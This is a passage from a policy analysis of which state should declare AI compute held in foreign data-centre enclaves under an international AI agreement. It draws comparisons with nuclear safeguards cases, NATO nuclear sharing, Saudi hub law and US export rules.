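| Facility | Foreign connection | Who declares | Agreement that applies | Who admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkuyu, Turkey | Russia's state nuclear company owns the operator | Turkey | Turkey's safeguards agreement and additional protocol | Turkey |
| Bushehr, Iran | Russia built the plant and supplies its fuel | Iran | Iran's safeguards agreement | Iran |
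| Urenco's plants in Germany and the Netherlands | Company with British, Dutch and German owners | The host states and Euratom, with divided duties | Joint agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and its member states, with an additional protocol | The state where the plant stands, alongside Euratom |
| Urenco's plant in Britain | Same company | Britain | Britain's safeguards agreement and additional protocol | Britain |
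| Urenco's plant in the United States | Same company | United States | US safeguards agreement and additional protocol | United States |

The Akkuyu nuclear plant, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, is the closest of these to an extended hub. Under a 2010 agreement between Russia and Turkey, the Russian state company Rosatom builds, owns and operates the plant through a company incorporated in Turkey, and Russia supplies the fuel. Turkey, which has the territory and the power to license the reactors, nevertheless declares the nuclear material and admits the IAEA inspectors.

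The choice matters because Russia is a nuclear-weapon state. If the fuel at Akkuyu counted as Russian because a Russian company owned the plant, it would fall outside compulsory safeguards, even though it was in a country that had agreed to accept them. Territorial attribution stops an operator from bringing its home state's lighter obligations with it. An AI agreement might well set different limits for different states, so the same problem could arise with O's company in H.

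Russia completed the reactor at Bushehr, Iran, which a German company had begun, and supplies its fuel. Iran's own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which dates from the 1970s, applies there. Iran becomes responsible for the fresh fuel by the time it reaches the plant. Russia takes back the spent fuel and becomes responsible for it by the time it arrives in Russia. If the returned fuel will not be under safeguards in Russia, the standard terms require Iran to arrange for Russia to confirm the transfer to the agency within three months.

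Bushehr is weaker evidence for a host rule than Akkuyu because most of its connections are to Iran anyway. An Iranian state company operates the plant, and Iranian law applies to it. Bushehr does show that Russia doesn't get a separate safeguards account in Iran through its role at the plant. In June, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that all field verification in Iran had stopped in February because of the military conflict (IAEA, 2026). He reported that inspections had resumed with a routine one at Bushehr, and that inspectors had not returned to any of Iran's other declared nuclear facilities during the reporting period.

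Urenco has owners in three countries, but each of its enrichment plants falls under the safeguards agreement that covers the plant's location. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company and German utilities own the rest, while the plants are in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. If nuclear material were attributed by ownership, every kilogram would have to be split among three countries, and none of the material at the American plant would be attributed to the United States. Urenco announced a second phase of expansion at that plant in June 2026, according to a digest from the Norwegian environmental foundation Bellona (2026), and the added capacity will also come under the American agreement.

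The German and Dutch plants are a little more complicated because Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community, keeps its own accounts of nuclear material. In the joint agreement, as Law Insider reproduces it, the member states accept safeguards on material within "their" territories or under "their" jurisdiction or control. Because the wording is plural, the same agreement would apply even if somebody argued that the German plant is partly Dutch through the Dutch government's share in the company.

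For Euratom's members without nuclear weapons, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and its partners divides reporting duties between the states and Euratom. Each state declares the research it funds or controls and its exports of listed equipment, and Euratom declares matters such as uranium mining. Both contribute to the descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites. Britain has its own protocol (UK government, 2024), under which it declares relevant fuel-cycle research in any country that it funds or controls, if the work involves or matters to a state without nuclear weapons. British-funded research at the Dutch plant could therefore appear in Britain's declaration while the uranium there stayed in the European accounts.

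### Zaporizhzhia under Russian control

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022, and Russia has controlled it since. The IAEA still applies Ukraine's safeguards agreement, in force since 1998, and additional protocol, in force since 2006. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) records that the agency's board refused in November 2022 to recognise Russia's attempts to take ownership of the plant.

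Ukraine could not account for material it could no longer reach. In a special report dated the day of the seizure, it told the IAEA that it had lost control of the nuclear material at every facility on the site. Ukraine remained the state party to its safeguards agreement, but it did not have to claim to know what was happening at the site. A host state could use a similar procedure for an enclave.

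The agency has kept staff at the plant continuously, and its teams in Ukraine usually include designated safeguards inspectors. In the summer of 2025 its cameras, seals and unattended monitors across the country sent all their data to Vienna. The agency reported no indication of a proliferation concern. It relied on equipment that could keep working without a Ukrainian official on site, which suggests that inspectors at an enclave should install their instruments before any dispute begins.

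Physical access has been much less complete. In July 2025 the IAEA team asked unsuccessfully to see the damage from a drone attack on the plant's training centre. Bellona's summary of the agency's report for 21 February to 1 June 2026 describes continuing restrictions. Russian security personnel kept the team out of the western part of the turbine halls at every unit. The team saw no heavy weapons in the areas it could visit but could not confirm there were none elsewhere. Some employees were less willing to speak openly when security personnel were present.

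Closing the turbine hall hinders judgments about safety and military use more than it hinders uranium accounting, because the fuel in reactors of this type does not pass through the hall. An AI data centre has no such separation, because the racks that inspectors would count are the same machines that would run any forbidden training.

The access problem had not been solved by September 2026. In a statement to the IAEA's board that month, the EU (2026) noted that, according to the agency's latest report, the IAEA still had only a limited ability to assess whether the principles for protecting the plant were being upheld. Ukraine's agreement governs the site, and the EU called Ukraine the plant's rightful owner, but it called on Russia to grant unrestricted and timely access. The IAEA's General Conference had made a similar demand of Russia in 2024.

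Visiting the plant can require cooperation from both Russia and Ukraine. Sputnik's *Ukraine Derails IAEA Chief's Visit to Zaporozhye Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry accused Ukraine of blocking a visit by Grossi and said Ukraine would not vouch for his safety if he entered through Russian territory. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and gave only Russia's account, so it remains uncertain why the visit failed. A month later, Vedomosti's *Гросси допустил визит на Запорожскую АЭС в ближайшем будущем* (2026) reported that Grossi had not ruled out a visit in the near future.

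Repairs to the plant's power lines have also needed the consent of both sides. World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported in September that a seventh local ceasefire was in place for such repairs, and quoted Grossi telling the agency's board that both sides had "engaged constructively" with the agency.

Bellona observes that the IAEA's regular updates have not explicitly called Zaporizhzhia a Ukrainian facility since March 2026, although the agency's formal report in June did. There is also no agreed plan for who should run the plant. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*, published in Arms Control Today, reports that the United States and Russia have proposed different arrangements and that Ukraine opposes both.

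Territorial attribution has kept the plant under a compulsory agreement through more than four years of occupation. If the agency had instead attributed the plant to the state controlling it, the material would have passed to a nuclear-weapon state with no duty to accept safeguards, and the seizure would have changed Ukraine's legal obligations. But the rule has not enabled Ukraine to open the rooms that Russian guards keep closed. A treaty body that relied on H's signature alone could likewise be kept out of the enclave.

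### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Turkey let a foreign company own a reactor but kept the reactor under Turkish law. Its regulator can demand records, send its own inspectors and withdraw a licence. Iran has the same kind of authority at Bushehr, as do the states that host Urenco's plants. H gives up much of that authority when it agrees to an enclave, and its officials may not even be allowed to enter.

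That loss affects the foundation of the safeguards system. The IAEA template requires each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the agency then checks the results with independent measurements. In deciding how closely to inspect a facility, the agency considers, among other things, how independent the operator is of the state's accounting system. H would have no accounting system of its own inside the enclave unless G agreed to one. Without that agreement, H would submit the company's figures as its own declaration.

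Akkuyu is therefore good evidence that foreign ownership and operation need not change which state declares a facility, but it doesn't show that a state can declare a site after giving up the right to regulate it. Zaporizhzhia is a closer comparison, because Ukraine has lost access to a site that its safeguards agreement still covers. But Ukraine lost access through an invasion, whereas H would give it up by contract and could ask for something in return before signing.

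After signing, H would also have more leverage than Ukraine. A nuclear plant needs outside electricity to cool its fuel safely, even when the reactors are shut down, so nobody can responsibly cut its supply to force access. H could disconnect the enclave without risking a disaster, although it might owe G and the company a great deal of money.

Another difference is that IAEA safeguards do not cap how much uranium a state may hold for peaceful use, so Turkey loses nothing and Russia gains nothing when the fuel at Akkuyu appears in Turkey's accounts. Under a cap on AI computing capacity, the enclave would use up capacity that H might want for its own companies. O might also welcome having its company's chips count against H, particularly if O had reached its own cap. The nuclear cases therefore support making the host declare the chips, but offer much less support for counting everything it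 declares against its cap.

Finally, H's control of its borders is less useful for AI than for uranium. Anyone who wanted to use fuel from Akkuyu in a weapon elsewhere would have to move it out of Turkey, past guards and customs. Border checks can establish what hardware is in the enclave, but the company there could still send a finished model abroad over a cable, and customers could use the chips from another continent.

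### Declaring a site the host may not enter

The most serious objection to a host rule is that H cannot honestly declare what it has promised not to look at. If H signs whatever G sends, the treaty body is in effect receiving G's declaration. If the figures are false, H could be in breach because of a lie it could not detect. H might refuse to sign out of caution, or it might cynically prefer not to know whether the figures are true.

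H can, however, make disclosure a condition of hosting. Before the enclave opened, G would agree that the operator must give H the number, type and serial numbers of the chips, update the list at fixed intervals and let H pass it to the treaty body. H's officials could receive the list without entering the hall. Saudi Arabia's draft hub law already attaches legal conditions to private and extended hubs, and a duty to report chips would be a modest addition.

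G would probably accept a count of its chips more readily than an inspection of its work. Nuclear safeguards have a similar arrangement, under which a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The agency neither approves the activity nor receives classified information about it, but the state must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. A guest government with secret work in the enclave could likewise disclose how many chips it had without disclosing the programs on them. That would be enough to check a cap on capacity, but not a limit on training runs.

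H could check parts of the list without entering the building. Suppose the company declared 50,000 H100s, half the true number. At 700 watts each, the declared chips would draw at most 35 megawatts. If H's grid operator measured 100 megawatts going into the building, cooling and other equipment would have to account for the remaining 65, which is implausible. H could then demand an explanation.

H could not tell from the electricity meter what kind of chips were inside. If the company replaced its H100s with processors that performed twice as many operations per watt, the enclave could hold 200,000 H100-equivalents at the same power draw. H would need customs records to notice the change. The Saudi ministry has offered to waive import duty on graphics processors, but customs officers can still count goods they do not tax. However, G might claim that its immunities covered the crates as well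 as the hall, much as diplomatic immunity covers an embassy's official bags. The hosting agreement would have to state that H could count the chips before they enter and after they leave.

H also needs a reason to insist on these terms when a guest would prefer to avoid them. IAEA safeguards provide one, because a state can face consequences without proof that it cheated. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, its board may report the matter to the UN Security Council. If an AI agreement treated an unverifiable enclave the same way, H would share the consequences of G's secrecy and have good reason to settle the disclosure terms before the first chip arrived.

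Competition between hosts could still weaken those terms. A guest that disliked H's conditions could move its data centre to a country with looser ones. A common rule for every host in the agreement would help, and control over chip supply would help more. Belfield proposes that states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI should be barred from importing advanced chips. Certification could require a host to obtain chip counts from every enclave in its territory. Hosts that promised complete secrecy would then struggle to get advanced chips for their data centres, at least while a few companies and countries dominated the supply.

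Enclaves that already existed when the agreement took effect would be harder to bring under such terms. H would have to reopen a contract in which it had promised not to inspect them, and G could refuse or ask for compensation. In the meantime, H could make a declaration similar to Ukraine's special report. H would declare the enclave's location and power supply, state that it could not confirm the number of chips, and leave the treaty body to pursue the missing figures with G.

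## The case for the guest state: nuclear weapons stationed abroad

If the treaty body has to ask G for missing figures anyway, negotiators could require G to declare the enclave from the start. G's law applies inside the hall, so G can order the company to count its chips, keep records of its training runs or stop a run, and can prosecute managers who refuse. H gave up most of those powers when it signed the hosting agreement.

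A guest rule would also close a loophole in a cap on computing capacity. If enclaves counted toward the host's cap, a guest state that had reached its own cap could keep expanding abroad, and other governments' programmes would use up H's allowance. Ten enclaves the size of the example would hold a million H100-equivalents, so H would have to refuse guests or negotiate a cap far above what its own companies needed.

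The Saudi draft law already supports attribution to the guest state. According to Reed Smith, the guest country would be responsible for a private hub's compliance with all relevant international legal requirements, which would presumably include an AI agreement that G had joined. For virtual hubs, the exclusive jurisdiction clause, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, also gives the foreign state's courts and authorities "responsibility and liability" for customers' content.

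The position is less clear for extended hubs. O'Connell writes that the operator accepts full responsibility for compliance and operations, whereas Pinsent Masons describes a guarantee from the guest government. Both could be right if the company answers to the Saudi authority and the guest government guarantees the company's conduct. But a government that guarantees a company's conduct has less control than one that runs the machines itself.

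Arms control has a precedent for assigning an object to the state that controls it, even when the object is in another country. For more than half a century, the United States has kept nuclear bombs in allied countries that have promised never to possess any.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

Under NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States stations nuclear bombs in allied countries, and most of those countries train their own pilots to deliver them. This arrangement must comply with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Outcome Pending Negotiations* (Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete, 2026) summarises the treaty as a bargain in which the five recognised nuclear powers promised not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and the other states promised not to obtain them.

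Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons, "or control over such weapons", to any recipient, directly or indirectly. Article II forbids every other party to receive such a transfer, or to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Neither article mentions territory. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore move a bomb into another country without breaching either article, provided that it transfers neither the bomb nor control over it. The treaty does not define "transfer" or "control".

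While the treaty was being negotiated, several allies asked the United States whether it would outlaw the US nuclear bombs stationed on their territory. The US government wrote answers and showed them to the Soviet Union in April 1967, and Soviet negotiators did not object. Under the US interpretation, the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". It covers bombs and warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them, so an ally may own the aircraft. Stationing bombs in an allied country transfers neither the weapons nor control over them "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would no longer govern.

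On this reading, Belgium hosts American bombs but does not possess nuclear weapons. The bombs remain American because the United States keeps custody of them. US troops guard them in underground vaults, and each bomb has an electronic lock that needs a code from the United States. Belgium provides the base and its outer security.

Those locks date from a time when American custody was much weaker in practice. In December 1960, members of a US congressional committee toured NATO bases and found allied fighters on alert with American bombs already attached, guarded in one case by a single American sentry. The bombs were legally in American custody, but an allied pilot could have taken off with one. In June 1962, President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 ordered locks for the US weapons in Europe. The locks allowed the United States to enforce the custody it already had in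 law.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear policies, lists five countries that host US nuclear bombs: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States does not publish the number of bombs, but the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated in 2023 that about 100 were at six bases in those countries.

### Russian weapons in Belarus

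Russia now makes the same kind of claim. In March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and said it had already supplied missile launchers and helped refit Belarusian aircraft to carry such weapons. In June 2023, Russia announced that deliveries had begun, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023).

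The number of weapons that have arrived in Belarus is uncertain. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, spoke of several dozen warheads in December 2024. ICAN wrote only that Russia and the United States "claim" to station weapons abroad. In 2026 Lithuania, a NATO member bordering Belarus, still called the deployment "announced".

Russia describes its custody of the weapons in much the same terms as the United States does. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on Russia's report to the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, quotes the report as stating that control over Russian weapons is permanently centralised and "is not transferred to anyone". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records Belarus's argument that NATO has long done the same thing. In Radio Belarus' *Belskaya*, a state media report, the Belarusian diplomat Larisa Belskaya calls the deployment defensive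 and fully consistent with the treaty.

Strategic Simplicity notes that Russia asserts its control of the weapons without explaining it, and that some of Lukashenko's statements are in tension with the claim. It also notes that NATO has defended its own arrangements in similar terms, saying that there were no transfers and that the United States kept control. Neither side lets outsiders check these claims, so other states have to rely on the word of the government making them.

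Russia does not accept that the same test clears NATO. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Belousov (2026) described NATO's hosts as "nominally" non-nuclear states and said there was no justification for treating their requests for legal assurances against nuclear attack like those of countries that take non-nuclear status seriously. Even if custody settles who possesses a weapon, other governments may still treat a state less favourably for hosting it. H should expect the same if a dangerous model is trained in G's enclave.

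In March 2026 France announced a variant of this arrangement called "forward deterrence", under which parts of its nuclear air force could deploy temporarily to allied countries. The French president alone would still decide whether to use a weapon, according to MP-IDSA's *2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), an analysis from an Indian defence institute. Three nuclear powers with very different interests therefore define possession by control rather than location, which is probably the best evidence that governments can accept such a rule.

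### The dispute at the 2026 Review Conference

Many other governments reject it. On 4 May 2026, Indonesia spoke at the Review Conference in New York for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. According to the UN's *Main Committee II* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the group called nuclear sharing a "clear violation" of Article I by the states that supply the weapons and of Article II by the states that receive them. It wanted sharing to end under any security arrangement, "in time of peace or in times of war", which would rule out the American exception for war.

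Some critics make the more limited complaint that nuclear sharing goes against the spirit of the treaty. MP-IDSA reports that South Africa told a preparatory meeting in 2024 that weapons on the soil of non-nuclear states were incompatible with the treaty's spirit and objectives, "if not the letter". Brazil also appealed to the treaty's spirit. Both countries come close to conceding that the American reading is legally tenable, and MP-IDSA concludes that sharing may not breach the treaty's explicit terms.

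The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a think tank, makes a more detailed legal argument in a 2024 report that MP-IDSA summarises. The association contends that sharing allows the United States to hand over control in wartime on certain conditions, and in peacetime helps the hosts acquire the ability to take control. MP-IDSA replies that the US president keeps ultimate control. That is a good answer for peacetime, but it is weaker once the president has released a bomb to an allied pilot, which is the situation the host's air force trains for.

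NATO relies mainly on history. Boris Ruge, an assistant secretary general, told the conference on 30 April that the arrangements pre-date the treaty and were well known when states negotiated and ratified it and when they extended it indefinitely in 1995 (speech summarised in NATO 2026). Finland added the practical argument that without NATO's nuclear protection, more countries might have built their own weapons.

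The historical argument works better against Russia than against China and some non-aligned states. Strategic Simplicity, which regards the accusations against NATO as untrue, notes that the Soviet Union helped make the treaty consistent with NATO's existing practice. Russia is therefore poorly placed to complain. China and these non-aligned states took no part in those talks and can credibly say they did not understand the practice when they joined. Washington published its answers to the allies only in July 1968, when the treaty was already open for signature.

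The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. A draft of 13 May had noted "ongoing discussion" of nuclear sharing and encouraged dialogue on Articles I and II. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, several NATO states resisted even that, and some wanted the text to mention the benefits of stationing weapons abroad. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the president of the conference dropped the language from the final draft.

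The failure had other causes as well. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes it largely to a quarrel between the United States and Iran over a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme. ICAN had proposed in 2023 that the parties settle the legality of sharing by a vote, but the 2026 conference held no such vote. The next conference is in 2031, when the dispute over what "control" means will be more than 60 years old.

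### How far the precedent helps the guest rule

Nuclear sharing supports G's claim to the enclave in one important respect. It shows that a state can keep an object as its own on foreign soil without the host acquiring it by providing the land. If custody determines possession, H can host 100,000 H100-equivalents without possessing them.

The rule rests on an interpretation that two superpowers accepted and that many other parties had no part in making. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by defining custody in its text and listing the known enclaves in an annex, so that every state knew what it was signing. G and H would have to disclose their arrangement early. If they refused, the other parties would at least know that an issue was unresolved.

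Inspection is a harder problem. Belgium accepts international safeguards on its civil nuclear material, but no international inspectors check the American bombs on Belgian soil. The bombs keep the status they would have in the United States, unlike the fuel at Akkuyu, which falls under Turkey's obligations. A custody rule for compute would likewise bring G's obligations into H, including any exemptions. This would do no harm if G had to declare everything and admit inspectors, but if the agreement gave G a higher limit on training runs than H, companies could use G's limit without leaving H.

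The bombs in Europe also provide no model for counting. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 and covered only long-range weapons. It barred each side from basing them outside its own territory, so nobody had to decide whose total a missile in a third country belonged to. Negotiators on AI could copy the ban and forbid parties to keep more than a set amount of compute abroad under their own law, but would-be hosts such as Saudi Arabia would have reason to object.

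Control of a data centre can change hands much faster than custody of a nuclear weapon. An American bomb can reach an allied pilot only if people at the base unlock and release it. In a crisis, G could send the passwords for the enclave to an allied government in a few seconds, with no visible change to the building or the chips. G could also give H's engineers accounts that stayed dormant until an emergency. Critics would have the same grounds for calling this a transfer in advance as they have with the training of the host's pilots.

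The agreement would therefore need a rule for handovers. If it applied the safeguards rule for shipments to custody, G would remain responsible until another state told the treaty body that it had taken control. This would cover an agreed transfer and give G a reason to report a seizure promptly, but it would do little if G and its ally both wanted to keep the transfer secret.

### Who has custody of a data centre

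Custody of a nuclear weapon is fairly easy to recognise, because the people who guard it also hold the codes and take orders from the government that owns it. In a data centre, different people may guard the racks, run the machines, hold the encryption keys and control the electricity supply. An AI agreement would have to specify which of these powers count as custody. The table shows who would probably hold each one in the three kinds of Saudi hub.

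| Test | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical guard | G inside the hall, H outside | The company inside, H outside | The local provider |
| Administrator access | G, if its own staff run the machines | The company | The local provider; customers control their own jobs |
| Encryption keys | G | G, the company or its customers, depending on the contract | Customers or the provider |
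| Power to switch off | G from inside; H by cutting the supply | The company; G by legal order; H by cutting the supply | The provider; H by legal order or by cutting the supply |

Physical guard is the closest match to the European bases. Whoever controls entry can stop people from removing chips, adding new ones or connecting the hall to another cluster. This is useful for enforcing a cap on capacity, since the guard can keep an accurate count of the hardware. It is much less useful for enforcing a limit on training runs, because a guard can see that a bomb is still in its vault but can't see what the chips are computing.

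For training runs, the best test is administrator access, meaning access to the accounts used to start and stop jobs, create users and install software. A state whose officials held the highest-level accounts could see the large jobs and refuse to run them. But these accounts can be used from anywhere, so G might hold them in its own capital, or a contractor in a fourth country might hold them for G. An inspector would need to know who could use the accounts in practice. A contract that only entitled G to ask the company for access would not be enough.

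Encryption keys resemble the codes for the bombs, but they protect a customer's model rather than the chips it runs on. A bomb is useless without its code, whereas a chip can still train another model without the key to the first. A state that holds the keys therefore has a good claim to the software but a poor one to the hardware. A licence built into each chip that expired unless renewed would be closer to the lock on a bomb. If G alone could renew the licences, it would have real custody of the chips even if a private company ran the hall.

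Nuclear sharing does not treat a veto as custody. Belgium could prevent its pilots from delivering a bomb by refusing to let them take off, but the bomb would still be American. Several parties can likewise stop the enclave. Supporters of the guest rule stress that G can order a shutdown, but by the same reasoning neither that power nor H's control of the electricity establishes custody. O'Connell reports that Saudi Arabia would pledge in its bilateral agreements to safeguard a private hub's connectivity and resources, so a host that had made such a pledge might break it by cutting the supply.

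A legal order can also arrive too late. The example enclave could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours. If G's regulator learned of such a run in the morning and spent the day preparing an order, the company could finish the model by evening. G could punish the company afterwards, and the threat of punishment would deter some breaches, but it would not give G the control that American troops have over a bomb in a locked vault.

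### Private, extended and virtual hubs compared

G's case is strongest for a private hub. If G's employees guard the hall, run the machines and hold the keys, G meets the first three tests and shares only the last with H. Saudi officials could still enter in an emergency, and the Saudi government could end the arrangement. Those powers resemble those of a state hosting a foreign base, which can ask the foreign troops to leave without first taking possession of their weapons. An agreement could reasonably require G to declare a private hub and count its chips toward G's cap.

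Outsourcing would weaken the claim. Suppose G built a private hub but hired the company from O to run it, keeping two officials on site to sign the monthly reports. G's law would still apply, and G would keep its immunities and perhaps the keys to its own data, but O's engineers would have the administrator accounts. The hub would be legally private but operate much like an extended one. An agreement that attributed compute by the hub's legal type would not account for this, so inspectors would have to check who ran the hub.

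In an extended hub, the law favours G, but G may hold none of the practical controls. The company's staff work inside the building and have the passwords. G's position resembles that of the United States in 1960, when a lone sentry stood between an allied pilot and an American bomb, but it may be weaker because G might have no guard at the site.

G could strengthen its control before it claimed the compute. It could station its own engineers at the site, hold one of two approvals needed for any large job, and keep the power to renew the chips' licences if the hardware allowed that. The approval requirement could apply above 10²² operations, the size at which the draft treaty requires a report. The enclave could reach that threshold in about four minutes at full use, so G would need staff or software available at all hours. The company might find this intrusive, but custody would require roughly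 this much control, and a government unwilling to exercise it would struggle to justify being treated as the custodian.

These requirements would also deter states from selling the use of their legal systems. A small country with no AI industry might have a large unused cap. For a fee, it could let the company put an enclave in H under its law, and the 100,000 H100-equivalents would then count toward that country's cap. A rule based on governing law alone would permit this. If the rule also required administrator access, the country would have to train and employ people who could run a very large cluster, which is slower and more expensive than signing an agreement.

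The guest rule fails for virtual hubs because the local provider has practical control of the hardware. A customer may hold the keys to its own model, and a court in its home country could order the customer to hand them over, but neither the customer nor the court would control the chips.

The foreign state does have some powers, which Al Tamimi & Company list as oversight, investigation and enforcement "in respect of the customer content". An order to delete a dangerous model might fall within these powers. An order to leave the processors idle would be much harder to justify, because the processors are not the customer's content and may also be serving other customers. According to O'Connell, Saudi authorities could also intervene if a foreign court's order threatened the kingdom's vital interests.

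Customers also change. Suppose firms from three countries rent 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents in a virtual hub, and the next month a firm from a fourth country replaces the first. If the hardware were attributed to the state whose law governs the content, half the data centre would move from one state's cap to another's even though no chips had moved. A government with no hosting agreement could therefore have to declare processors it did not know about, because a company from its country had rented them in Riyadh.

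## The case for the operator's home state

A data centre's customers may change often, but the same company usually runs it throughout. A company headquartered in O runs the 100,000 H100-equivalents in H, no matter who rents them. An agreement could therefore require O to declare all the AI chips its companies run, at home or abroad, and count them toward O's cap.

Under a home-state rule, a few governments could make most of the declarations, because a few companies supply much of the world's rented computing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the market leaders, followed by Alibaba and Tencent. The United States and China would between them declare all five companies' chips in every country.

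These companies also keep records that inspectors would want. A cloud provider bills customers according to how many chips they use and for how long, so it knows the most that each customer could have computed. If one customer rented the whole enclave for a month, the bill would show that the customer could have completed a run of about 10²⁶ operations. The bill would not show whether the customer had trained a model or run an existing one, but a regulator would know whom to ask. If a customer split a run between the enclave and the company's data centre in O, the company's accounts would include both halves.

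### The nationality principle

States usually base their authority over a data centre on territory. International law also recognises the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks", because a government can use its authority over a company to reach a data centre outside its borders. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that operators could keep records, check what AI companies say about their compute use, and enforce regulations.

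The United States and China already apply this principle to data, through laws that compel their companies to hand it over at the government's request, wherever they store it. O could pass a similar law for compute, ordering every company based there to report the chips it runs worldwide and to refuse any training run above the agreed limit. The company's directors and much of its money would probably be in O, where its courts could easily reach them.

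However, the nationality principle lets O make rules for the company but gives it no right to enforce them in another state's territory. O's officials could search the head office, but they could not enter the enclave unless H and G let them in. G could also make it a crime to disclose what happens there, and the company would then have to break one state's law to obey the other's. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that several governments may claim authority over the same data centre, but that a claim brings control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and existing agreements allow it. An AI agreement could remove the conflict over disclosure by requiring every party to let operators report to their home states.

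Subsidiaries complicate the principle. A company's nationality traditionally depends on where it is incorporated, so a Saudi subsidiary of an American cloud company would be Saudi. Since the draft hub law requires Saudi providers for virtual hubs, a home-state rule that used this test would attribute every virtual hub to Saudi Arabia, as a host-state rule would.

The rule would attribute the compute to O only if it were based on the subsidiary's ultimate parent rather than the subsidiary itself. Governments have clashed over this approach before. In 1982 the United States ordered foreign subsidiaries of American companies not to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered one of them to deliver anyway, and the United States lifted the ban within months.

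### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues estimated how far a home state's authority over operators might extend. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, worth a combined $360 billion. Some were supercomputers or cloud services, and some were only planned. For each country, they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and searched by hand if it gave no clear result. They collected data from news reports, government announcements and industry reports until the third quarter of 2024, and checked every entry themselves. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

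Most projects did not publish how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy for compute.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company or body | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
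| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value and more than half of the AI total. This supports the claim that one home state could reach a great deal of compute abroad. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where the researchers found both American and Chinese operators, so a home-state rule would divide the compute there between two rival powers.

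Projects with no identified operator are a serious problem for the rule, because nobody could say which state should declare them. They also make the American share very uncertain. The US share of value would stay at 48 per cent if none of the unassigned value had an American operator, and rise to 84 per cent if all of it did. For AI projects the range would be 56 to 81 per cent. Richardson and colleagues note that American companies run about 75 per cent of the value with a known operator, so 48 per cent may be too low. But news reports are more likely to name Microsoft than a small local firm, so 75 per cent is probably too high for the unassigned value.

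Governments may find it easier to identify operators than the gap in public records suggests. Some of the projects were only planned and may not have had an operator yet, and a host government can ask whoever applies for a building permit or a grid connection who will run the site. An agreement could require hosts to name the operator of every large data centre. It could also count the chips toward the host's cap until another party accepted them, which would give H a strong reason to find out who ran each site.

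The dataset has other weaknesses. Construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts, so a dollar of investment does not always buy the same amount of compute. Public information about China is scarce. The standard question was about "sovereign compute projects", so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centres. The data are also too old to include the large Gulf projects announced in 2025.

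Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76 per cent of the world's compute. They start from an outside estimate that 54 per cent is on American soil and add 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. This combines territory with nationality, whereas a strict home-state count would leave out foreign companies' data centres in the United States. Such a count would still probably assign most of the world's AI compute to one country.

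### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the United States tried to ration AI chips by both destination and company headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States imposed the rule unilaterally, without a treaty, but the rule still had to specify whose allowance each chip would use up.

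Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners could generally buy chips for sites within that group without a licence. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 combined. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the allocation was worth roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a country could double its allocation by giving Washington certain assurances. If H had done so, the example enclave alone would have used up the doubled allocation.

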